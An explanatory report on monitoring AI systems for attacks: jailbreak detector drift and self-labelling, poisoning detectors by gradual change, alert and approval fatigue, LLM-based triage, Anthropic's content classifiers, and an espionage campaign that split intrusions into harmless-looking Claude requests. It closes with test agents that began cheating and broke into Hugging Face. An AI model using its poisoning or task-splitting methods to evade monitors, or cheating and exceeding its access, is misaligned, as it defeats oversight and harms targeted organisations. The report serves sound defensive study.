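Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to chatbots in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Each jailbreak combines a harmful request with an exploit, the reusable text that gets around a model's safety training.

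About 900 of the jailbreaks are dated examples from online forums and similar sites, which the researchers checked by hand. To simulate the other 3,000, they drew ten exploits for each day from a set of 76 taken from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Half of the draws favoured exploits with many votes, to imitate novices who pick a well-known jailbreak. The other half favoured exploits that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest ones.

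The detector was Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model trained to classify prompts. When trained on only the first month of data, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its performance declined much less than Drebin's, but the data make the task easier. The 76 exploits appear an average of about 40 times each, so later prompts often reuse an exploit from the training month with a different request.

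Piet and colleagues then let the detector update itself without further human labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector trains on them.
2. The detector labels each prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. The system treats these labels as correct and adds the prompts to the training data.
4. The detector retrains on all the data so far and labels the following week's prompts.

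At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Retraining it weekly on its own labels reduced this to 0.3%, the same rate as weekly retraining on correct labels.

### When self-labelling works

A detector can learn from its own answers when new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the current version to recognise them, but different enough for the next version to learn something from them.

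Suppose a detector recognises any jailbreak within 10 units of its training examples on some scale of similarity, and popular jailbreaks move 4 units a week. If it never retrains, it starts missing them in the third week, when they are 12 units away. If it retrains every week on data it has labelled itself, it can keep recognising them indefinitely, because each week's jailbreaks are only 4 units from the previous week's. If it retrains every four weeks, it labels the jailbreaks of the third and fourth weeks harmless, and the next version learns to let them through.

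The pattern was similar in experiments where the detector started with only one week of human labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. A detector that never retrained caught 95.5%.

| Retraining | With correct labels | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

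The benefit of self-labelling almost disappeared when the detector was retrained less often. Some shortcuts were worse than not retraining. A detector that started with a full month of labels caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate with no retraining, but 97.8% when it retrained only on the half of the data it was least certain about.

Malware researchers call this failure self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) explains that drift makes a detector's predictions less reliable, and using the wrong ones as labels leads to more errors. In *MORPH* (2024), self-labelled updates lowered the F1 of an Android malware detector by a further 2.65% after drift. Barbero and colleagues tested a related detector, DroidEvolver, over two years. Self-labelling kept it stable until the last four months, when wrong labels built up and its performance collapsed. Ten months of success with jailbreaks is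 therefore weak evidence that the loop would stay stable for years.

Another problem is that attacks are rare, yet they make up about 17% of the prompts in the jailbreak dataset, which breaks the third rule for a fair test. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector would correctly label nearly 3,900 of the dataset's prompts as jailbreaks and mislabel about 20 harmless ones. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, it would correctly label about 100 jailbreaks in a million prompts and mislabel about 1,000 harmless ones. The next version would then train on "jailbreaks" that were mostly harmless prompts. A provider could have people check the flagged prompts first, but the loop would then need human labelling.

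### A monitor that tests what a jailbreak does

Self-labelling can't help with an attack so unfamiliar that the detector misses it from the start. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt works as a jailbreak:

1. An automated filter selects prompts to which the model gave a harmful response.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from the harmful request.
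3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each concerning a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model that normally refuses them.
4. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

The last two steps help separate reusable exploits from prompts that produced one harmful response for another reason. For example, a long role-play about violence may keep producing violence whatever request the monitor inserts, but this counts as only one kind of harm.

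At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced a harmful response, fewer than the self-labelling detector did. The monitor did better than the detector on two automated attacks absent from the dataset: GCG, which appends the machine-made strings discussed earlier, and AutoDAN, another program that generates jailbreaks. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful responses and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, compared with 14% and 10% for the detector.

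The monitor's accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months. The detector reads the whole prompt, both content and form, but the wording it learned still went out of date. An exploit's effect on the model changes less than its wording because the attacker needs that effect. However, the monitor acts only after the model has produced a harmful response, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks for analysts than to blocking them.

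Piet and colleagues limited the main study to reusable, human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message. They also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. The prompts are now three years old, and today's attackers can use far more capable models to write new jailbreaks, so drift could be faster now than it was in 2023.

### Holding out whole types of jailbreak

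Another way to simulate new attacks is to remove one type of jailbreak from the training data and then test the detector on that type. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* with BERT, an older, smaller kind of language model, trained as a classifier. It caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when every type could appear in training.

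| Type held out | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming to switch on an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 100% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 96% |
| Asking it to play a character | 96% |
| Giving a moral reason to break the rules | 92% |

This may still fit the prediction that detectors will catch variants of known attacks better than new kinds. The first three types all pretend to give the model special powers, so holding out one leaves two similar types in the training data. Moral appeals were the most distinct type, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other type. The classifier also caught far more of these held-out jailbreaks than Piet and colleagues' detector caught of the automated attacks, which differ much more from jailbreaks that people write. How well a detector handles a new attack seems to depend on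 how much the attack differs from the old ones, and attacks labelled a "new type" can differ from them a little or a lot.

The separation between types was also imperfect. Hawkins and colleagues labelled a small set of jailbreaks by hand and sorted the rest with a classifier that was just over 80% accurate. Some examples of the held-out type may therefore have remained in the training data under another label.

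### Noticing an unfamiliar source of attacks

Even when a detector cannot recognise each new attack, a defender may be able to tell that a series of attacks comes from a new source. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for this, called Persist-3, in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. They define a source as one attack method applied to one model, and ask whether any known source could explain the latest attack prompts.

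Persist-3 compares the model's internal representation of each prompt with examples from every known source. As in the quarantine method, it calculates roughly what share of a source's examples are at least as unusual as the new prompt. It converts this share *p* into evidence against the source, −ln *p*, so a share of 50% counts as 0.7 and a share of 1% as 4.6. It then averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts, and raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

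Suppose there are two known sources and the threshold is 2.5. If the average evidence is 0.9 against one source and 4.2 against the other, there is no alarm, because the lowest average is below the threshold and the first source explains the prompts well. Averages of 3.8 and 4.2 would set off an alarm, because neither source explains the prompts well. Using the lowest average lets attackers switch between known methods without setting off many alarms.

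Qian and colleagues proved that when the last twelve prompts all come from one known source, the chance of an alarm has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises above that source's usual level of evidence. They also proved that when the prompts come from a new source and the average evidence against every known source exceeds the threshold, the chance of detection approaches 1 exponentially as the window of prompts grows.

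The second guarantee can be weak for short windows. With ten known sources, 99 calibration examples for each, and evidence that exceeds the threshold by 2 on average, the formula guarantees only a 31% chance of detection at a given moment for a window of ten prompts, compared with 98% for a window of twenty. It gives no guarantee for a new source that is too similar to a known one.

The proofs assume that the prompts from each source are independent and arrive in an unbroken run, and that the defender fixes all settings beforehand. The method also requires a stream that contains only attack prompts. In practice, another detector would have to separate attack prompts from harmless traffic, and that detector would be most likely to miss the new attacks that Persist-3 is meant to detect.

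The tests used streams of 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from a new one. Persist-3 detected the new source in 46% of these streams, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. Adding either version to one of two existing jailbreak detectors stopped 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded, assuming that a stricter review would block every prompt after an alarm.

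### Poisoning by gradual change

Attackers can evade a detector by changing the attack to suit it, which is called mimicry. If the detector updates itself, they can also change the detector by feeding it misleading data, which is called poisoning. They can do this slowly enough that no single step looks abnormal.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a large backbone network. The detector learned the main patterns in which traffic rose and fell each week, then flagged traffic that did not fit them. The simulated attacker first added irregular traffic to the route it planned to flood, so that the detector would learn to expect large swings there.

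Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. After the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week, the detector missed 24%. In the "Boiling Frog" version, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues compared growth rates and found that slower increases took many more weeks to achieve the same result but were harder to notice.

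In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) explained why adapting a detector to drift makes it easier to poison. They studied a detector that represents each item as a point, calculates the centre of its training points, and flags anything more than a distance *r* from the centre. The attacker repeatedly adds a point just inside this limit, on the side nearest the planned attack. The detector accepts each point and includes it in the average, which moves the centre slightly towards the attack.

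If the detector keeps a fixed number *n* of points and discards old data as new data arrive, each poisoned point moves the centre by *r*/*n*, so moving it by *D* times *r* takes *nD* points. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point moves the centre less than the one before, and the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. The table shows the difference when *n* is 1,000.

| Distance the centre must move | Poisoned points, old data forgotten | Poisoned points, all data kept |
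|---|---|---|
| 1 × *r* | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3 × *r* | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
| 5 × *r* | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

A detector with a long memory resists poisoning because new data barely affect it, but for the same reason it adapts slowly when normal activity really changes. Shortening the memory helps the detector keep up with drift but also makes it easier to poison.

Attackers can still poison a detector that is retrained only on data that raised no alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes successful attacks under this precaution, in which each poisoned sample is a small enough change to avoid raising an alarm. The detector's design may matter, however, as *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) argues that some neural-network detectors resist gradual poisoning better.

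Limiting the attacker's share of the training data is a stronger defence. In Kloft and Laskov's model, harmless traffic keeps pulling the centre back. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05 × *r* on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by *r*, the attacker would have to supply half of the data. An operator can also stop retraining when false alarms rise, because a centre that has moved towards an attack is further from some harmless traffic.

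This defence suits a detector that learns from all of a chatbot's users, because few attackers could supply a large share of the prompts. It doesn't suit a detector that compares each user with their own past, because whoever controls an account supplies all of its new data and can gradually make almost anything look normal.

The self-labelling loop for jailbreaks has a similar weakness in principle. An attacker could send prompts that the detector labels harmless, each a little closer to a working jailbreak, and the loop would add them to the harmless examples. Piet and colleagues did not test this attack. Their detector keeps all its past data, which may offer some protection, but they note that retraining becomes more expensive as the data grow. Discarding old prompts to save money could make poisoning easier.

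### When the system itself changes

None of these studies measured how a model upgrade or a new agent feature changes normal activity. Piet and colleagues assumed the model stays the same. Persist-3 relies on one model's internal representations, so after an upgrade the defender would have to collect new examples from every known source.

The indirect evidence suggests that such changes could be abrupt. An update to an agent program could shift a measurement as much as switching programs shifted the count of temporary files. An agent that becomes able to start helper agents might make ten times as many tool calls for the same task. Self-labelling would not help, because it relies on each change being small.

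Operators know in advance when an upgrade will happen, unlike a new attack, so they have time to retest the detector on harmless sessions. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms. These sessions would still not include the new things that users try once the upgrade is available.

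## Studies of the people who receive the alerts

Even a detector that keeps up with changing attacks only produces alerts, and somebody has to decide what each one means. In many organisations, this is the job of a security operations centre, a team of analysts that monitors networks and computers. Researchers worry that these analysts develop alert fatigue, which means they pay less attention because they receive too many alerts, most of them false. People who review suspicious prompts or approve an AI agent's actions may have the same problem.

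### What analysts call a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven operations centres, most of them in the UK. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently reported security events that had not happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for a single centre, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. The study is therefore better evidence of how analysts think than of how often alerts are false.

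Many of the alerts that analysts dismiss are technically correct. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where no security event took place, from a "benign trigger", where the event took place but had a legitimate reason. For example, a signature that detects outdated versions of Java produces a flood of alerts at companies that run them. Another signature matches "drop table", a database command that intruders use to delete data. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, so every sale raised an alert. The analysts could not turn the signature off because real attacks contain the same words.

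A more accurate signature would not remove most benign triggers, because the signature already matches what it describes. Anomaly detectors have the same problem when they correctly flag unusual but harmless activity. In both cases the analyst needs to know why the activity happened, which is usually recorded somewhere else or not at all. In one centre, analysts investigated a surge of network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. The networking team sat next to them but could not explain the traffic.

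Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the operations centre of a US supercomputing facility. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from failed attacks, and only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The precision of these alerts is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. An AI provider similarly has to decide whether to count jailbreak attempts that the model refuses.

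The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, which is about 2,700 per person even on the lower figure, although from 2020 an automatic system handled some of them by blocking the sender. The centre allows connections from researchers all over the world, so it may attract more alerts than a company network would. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks from those years and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

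Counting individual alerts somewhat overstates the analysts' work, because one attack can produce many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server and used it to scan other computers and guess their passwords. The attack set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all about the server's behaviour after the break-in. A system that grouped these alerts would have given the analysts one case to investigate.

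### How false alarms affect judgement

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alarms make people worse at recognising real ones. The analysis covered 51 university volunteers, who each judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", such as one user logging in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later. Many of the false alarms had innocent causes, such as software that disguises the user's location. One group received 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other received 7 true and 43 false.

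| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms caught (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The large fall in precision does not show that the second group judged alarms less well, because the base rate of true alarms affects a human reviewer's precision just as it affects a detector's. Suppose a person catches 80% of true alarms and wrongly passes on 25% of false ones. With 25 true alarms in 50, that person's precision is 76%. With seven in 50, it is 34%.

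The extra time is a real drawback, but the experiment lasted only an hour, so it could not measure the effect of weeks of false alarms. True alarms were also far more common than in practice. Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people were worse at catching malicious emails only when these made up just 1% of the total. Other experiments have found that people who know how often an alarm system is right tend to act on its alarms about that often. If analysts did this with a detector that is right once in 10,000 alerts, they would ignore nearly every alert.

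### The Target breach

In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card records from Target, a US retailer, even though its security software had detected part of the intrusion. *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014) is the account that Target's chief financial officer gave to the US Senate. Target's computers logged more than a billion activities a day, which software reduced to a few hundred events for the operations centre. Staff there opened dozens of cases a day. The intruders entered on 12 November, and the staff evaluated some of their activity. Target began its investigation only a month after the intruders entered, when the Justice Department had reported suspicious activity on cards used in Target's shops.

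The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) adds detail from press reports and outside experts. A malware detector called FireEye reportedly raised urgent alerts on 30 November and again around 2 December, as the thieves installed and updated the program that would send the stolen data out. They began sending it out on 2 December. FireEye could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. A Target spokeswoman told Dark Reading, in *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, that the team had decided the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up".

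The Target breach has become a standard example of alert fatigue. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) write in *NODOZE* that Target's staff dismissed the alerts because similar ones were common. Senate staff, however, raised frequent false alarms only as a possible explanation, and Mulligan said that Target was still examining the judgements its staff had made.

A few hundred events a day is also far fewer than Yang and colleagues found at the supercomputing facility, so volume alone may not explain the mistake. One FireEye alert reportedly reached the staff under the generic name "malware.binary", which gave them little idea of its importance. FireEye had also reportedly identified the outside servers that would receive the stolen data. An alert that listed those servers first might have led to a different decision.

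### Ranking alerts by their history

Hassan and colleagues built NoDoze to show analysts the most suspicious alerts first. It ranks alerts from an existing detector by how rare the surrounding events are.

The researchers tested NoDoze at a company's research laboratory with staged attacks. In one, an employee downloads a malicious program that connects to other computers and encrypts their files. The employee's computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic tool, which also makes an unusual connection. The existing detector flags both connections, which look alike in isolation. NoDoze traces each connection back to its causes and forward to its effects, and checks how often each kind of event has happened in the company before. The malicious chain includes the print service starting a program that reads and writes many files, which had never happened there, while the technician's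 chain consists of routine commands.

A whole chain of events can reveal more than a single event does, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. If each of three steps follows the one before it half the time, the chain has a probability of 1 in 8. If the steps instead have probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/50, the chain has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The second chain is 1,250 times less likely than the first, but an analyst who looked only at the first step would see a fivefold difference.

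Over five days, 191 computers produced 364 alerts, of which 50 came from staged attacks and 314 were false. NoDoze could dismiss 84% of the false alerts while keeping all 50 from attacks, which would raise precision from 14% to about 50%. Hassan and colleagues estimated that this would save about 90 hours of work, at 20 minutes per false alert. In one staged theft, the attacker set off extra alerts to keep the analysts busy, and NoDoze ranked the alert for the theft above them.

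However, Hassan and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 364 alerts, so it might filter out some real attacks in new data. Staged attacks made up a large share of those alerts. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, the rate Yang and colleagues measured, the same reduction would still leave about 1,600 false alerts for each real one. NoDoze also cannot recover an attack that the first detector missed.

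NoDoze counts how often particular programs, files and connections occur together, without interpreting what a file or message says. Its improvement therefore came from measuring many related events together instead of one alone. The same method could suit agents that do repetitive work, where a record of past sessions would show which chains of tool calls are rare. It would be less useful for a general coding agent, whose harmless sessions often contain new chains.

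### How people review an agent's actions

Users of coding agents review actions much as analysts review alerts. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led people to stop paying close attention to what they approved, which it calls "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the share at 97%.

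A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who checked every request and refused only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests they know to be dangerous and count how many users refuse them.

Anthropic ran such an experiment, according to Hyrax, a software blog. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate did not decline.

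The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alert fatigue. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot account for most of their mistakes. They may have trusted the agent from the start or not understood what the commands would do. Shorter sessions would help with fatigue but not with either of these. Testers may also be less careful than people working with their own files.

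Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single actions by reflex. A plan does explain more of what the agent intends to do than a single command. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work, so the difference is an uncertain measure of attention to safety.

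Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though the company was assessing its own product. The classifier's value also depends on how much harmless work it interrupts, which the detection rates in the experiment don't measure.

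### Language models as analysts

If a language model can review an agent's commands, it may also be able to sort security alerts. A model does not get tired, and it can interpret log entries in addition to counting them. If it could safely dismiss most false alerts, the limits of human attention would matter much less.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, tested this approach with a system called SHIELD. An anomaly detector finds periods of unusual activity in a computer's logs. SHIELD then selects the most suspicious events and those related to them, and a language model investigates them, using a summary of normal activity for comparison. The table compares SHIELD's precision with that of the best earlier system tested on each dataset.

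| Dataset | Best earlier system | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA-E3 | 32% | 98% |
| NodLink simulated data | 9% | 69% |
| ATLASv2 | 45% | 96% |

On DARPA-E3, false detections fell from about two per correct detection to about one per 60 correct ones. These figures are averages over parts of each dataset. Precision also does not measure how many attacks a system dismisses, so a model can achieve high precision by reporting only the most obvious attacks.

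In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues gave language models logs and asked for signs of an attack, without further help. Every model recognised a well-known password-stealing program by its name. The models were more likely to dismiss an attack when the attacker had disguised the tools, for example by renaming one "vUgefal". They also tended to label harmless but uncommon behaviour as malicious. They therefore behaved partly like signature detectors and partly like anomaly detectors, and had weaknesses of both.

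In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared language models with older detectors on 75 login scenarios. The best model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, received a description of each scenario and seven behavioural cues to consider, and missed 11.8% of the anomalies. Wazuh, which uses written rules, missed 68.6%, and the statistical detector in OpenSearch missed 74.5%. The model's advantage was largest on subtle cases, where it caught 16 of 20 anomalies, compared with four for Wazuh and three for OpenSearch.

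Reading for meaning improved detection in this test but did not solve the problem of false alarms. The published rates imply that the model wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal scenarios, while Wazuh flagged one and OpenSearch none. With so few scenarios, the true rates are uncertain. But if the model flagged 8% of normal logins and one login in 1,000 were anomalous, it would raise about 91 false alarms for each real one.

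### A second detector has its own base rate

A language model that sorts alerts is a second detector, and its base rate is the share of the first detector's alerts that are real. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the first detector flagged 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts, so the model's base rate is 0.9% instead of 0.01%. Its task is much easier than the first detector's, but attacks are still rare.

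The odds that an alert is real after both checks are

odds after both checks = odds before any check × *L*₁ × *L*₂

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two detectors. The second ratio has to come from items that the first detector has already flagged. If the detectors' errors are independent, it is the same as the model's ratio on ordinary traffic. If both detectors find the same harmless prompts suspicious, it is lower.

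If the model confirms 81 of the 90 flagged attacks, its usefulness depends on how many of the flagged harmless prompts it also confirms as attacks.

| Share of flagged harmless prompts that the model also flags | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 45% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 30% | about 3,000 | 2.6% |

A test on ordinary prompts might give the figure in the first row even if the real figure is in the third. Harmless items that have already set off one detector are often the ones that most resemble attacks, and Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged such sessions far more often than ordinary ones. A provider should therefore test the model on the first detector's false alarms.

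The two detectors are more likely to make independent errors if they use different information. For example, the first might count an agent's network connections, and a model could then compare their destinations with the user's request. A legitimate download that opened many connections would set off the first check but pass the second. Two language models that read the same transcript are more likely to make the same mistakes. An anomaly detector and a second-stage model that treats uncommon behaviour as malicious are also more likely to do so, which may be why SHIELD gives its model a summary of normal activity.

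A good pair of detectors would miss the same attacks but flag different harmless prompts. If the model fails only on attacks that the first detector has already missed, it dismisses none of the 90 that reach it.

It is hard to check whether the model dismisses real attacks. In the first row of the table, it dismisses nine attacks along with about 9,900 harmless prompts, so a person reviewing dismissed alerts at random would read about 1,100 to find one attack. Planting known attacks among the alerts, as in the experiment with coding agents, takes less work, but it tests only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant.

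### What an alert has to contain

Analysts still have to understand the alerts that remain. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, asked 12 full-time analysts at a European operations centre to decide whether each of six cases from the centre was a real security problem, and to explain why. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or confident analysts did not give more accurate explanations.

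An analyst choosing between two answers can be right for the wrong reason, but the cause of an alert determines what to do next. In one case, a scheduled security scan had set off 15 alerts. An analyst who knows this can exclude the scanner from future alerts, while one who guesses that the activity is harmless will get the same alerts after the next scan. The company's equipment list identified the scanner, but some analysts in the study complained of missing information even though they had the tools to find it. If alerts included the machine's role, analysts wouldn't have to look it up.

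Alahmadi and colleagues say that a usable alert should be reliable, explain why the detector raised it, help the analyst test possible causes, include the local context, and suit the organisation that receives it. Their interviewees had often received only a one-sentence description from commercial tools whose detection logic was secret. The local context can include business events. One team investigated a large flow of data to another company before learning that their customer had just bought that company.

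Too much information about an alert can be as unhelpful to an analyst as too little. In the staged ransomware attack, the full history of the alert contained 5,948 programs, files and connections. NoDoze reduced this to 19 and kept every step of the attack. An analyst could read the shorter version in a few minutes.

For an agent, an alert based only on form might read "212 tool calls, above the normal range". The reviewer would learn that the session was long, but not whether to stop it. A more useful alert might read "The user asked for a summary of an invoice. The invoice contained an instruction to send out the customer list, and the agent has drafted an email with that list to an address it has never used". The reviewer can then block the email and remove the invoice. Counts and past records can show that the address is new, but establishing the rest requires reading the request, the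 invoice and the email.

A language model can write such an alert, but it may invent a plausible cause, as the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study sometimes did. The alert should therefore include the original request, the suspicious passage and the pending action, so the reviewer can check the explanation before acting on it.

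## Case reports from AI systems in use

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers planted the attacks, so they knew what there was to find. A company that runs an AI system doesn't know which attacks, if any, are in its own traffic. A few companies have published accounts of how they monitor real users and agents, and what their monitoring did during an attack.

### Anthropic's content classifiers

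*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's defence against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work for many harmful requests. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and allowed kinds of content. Such a list might allow questions about how nerve agents affect the body but not instructions for making one. Anthropic generates training examples from the list, rewrites them in many forms, and adds large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

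An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the response as the model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway. The output classifier blocks several common jailbreaks, including GCG's machine-generated strings, because instructions for a weapon look much the same whatever prompt produced them. The input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier, such as a request to write the answer in code.

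With both classifiers running, refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. A service that handles a million requests a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces both figures by checking traffic in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Suppose the first check takes 2 units of computation per exchange and the second takes 100. If the first sends 5% of exchanges to the second, the average is 2 + 5% × 100, or 7 units instead of 100. As with the two-stage checks described earlier, a false alarm in the first stage wastes only computing time, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

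The new system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of those million requests were attacks and the system caught them all, it would also refuse 400 harmless requests, for a precision of 20%. This is far better than most detectors in this report would achieve at that base rate, but short of the standard of one false alarm in 10,000 harmless items. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the actual precision, because the share of attacks in the traffic is unknown.

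Anthropic also tested a linear probe, the same simple kind of classifier that Tehabsim and colleagues tried on smaller models. The probe uses the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4 across all its layers. It adds little computation, because Claude has already done most of the work to answer the user. Anthropic trained the probe on graded scores from a full-sized classifier instead of yes-or-no labels, and found that a quarter of the training data was enough. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, the probe resisted attacks almost as well as small separate classifiers did. Combining a probe with a separate classifier gave better protection with less computation.

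These systems learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless content, so they are not anomaly detectors. They flag an exchange because of its subject, even if its form is ordinary. They should flag a polite request for a nerve agent but not a bizarre, harmless prompt. The constitution works somewhat like a set of signatures that describe subjects instead of strings of characters, so rewording a request should not be enough to evade it.

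This design fits Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning is better at finding similarities than novelties. It also has the narrow task they recommended, since most conversations are nowhere near the subjects on the list. Anthropic's choice suggests that reading content was the more practical way to keep false refusals low, though it doesn't prove that anomaly detection would have failed on the same traffic. The drawback is that Anthropic can add a category and generate new examples only after someone has thought of that kind of harm.

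### An espionage campaign made of ordinary requests

Classifying each exchange by its content works less well when an attacker splits a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, broke into a handful of them.

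The attackers' software split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences, and real testers do make such requests. A detector that examined one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack, even if it interpreted each request correctly.

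The shape features of the activity as a whole looked much less ordinary. At its peak, the activity involved thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several operations per second, faster than anyone could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was analysing stolen material and not explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

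However, Anthropic presents the pace and volume as evidence that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work itself, not as what led to detection. It reports only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. That phrase suggests that evidence accumulated over many requests, but Anthropic does not say which measurement raised the alarm or whether a content classifier was involved. It also doesn't give the date of the first malicious request, so the detection delay is unknown.

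An analyst could not have identified an attack from the pace of requests alone. Several requests per second indicate a program rather than a person typing, but many businesses also run Claude from programs. To recognise an intrusion, the analyst would need to know the purpose of the requests, for example that they were probing a bank that had not hired testers.

An attacker can also send requests more slowly. Sending 10,000 requests takes just under an hour at three per second and about a week at one per minute. That delay might ruin a theft that depends on speed, but a patient spy could accept it. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

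### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

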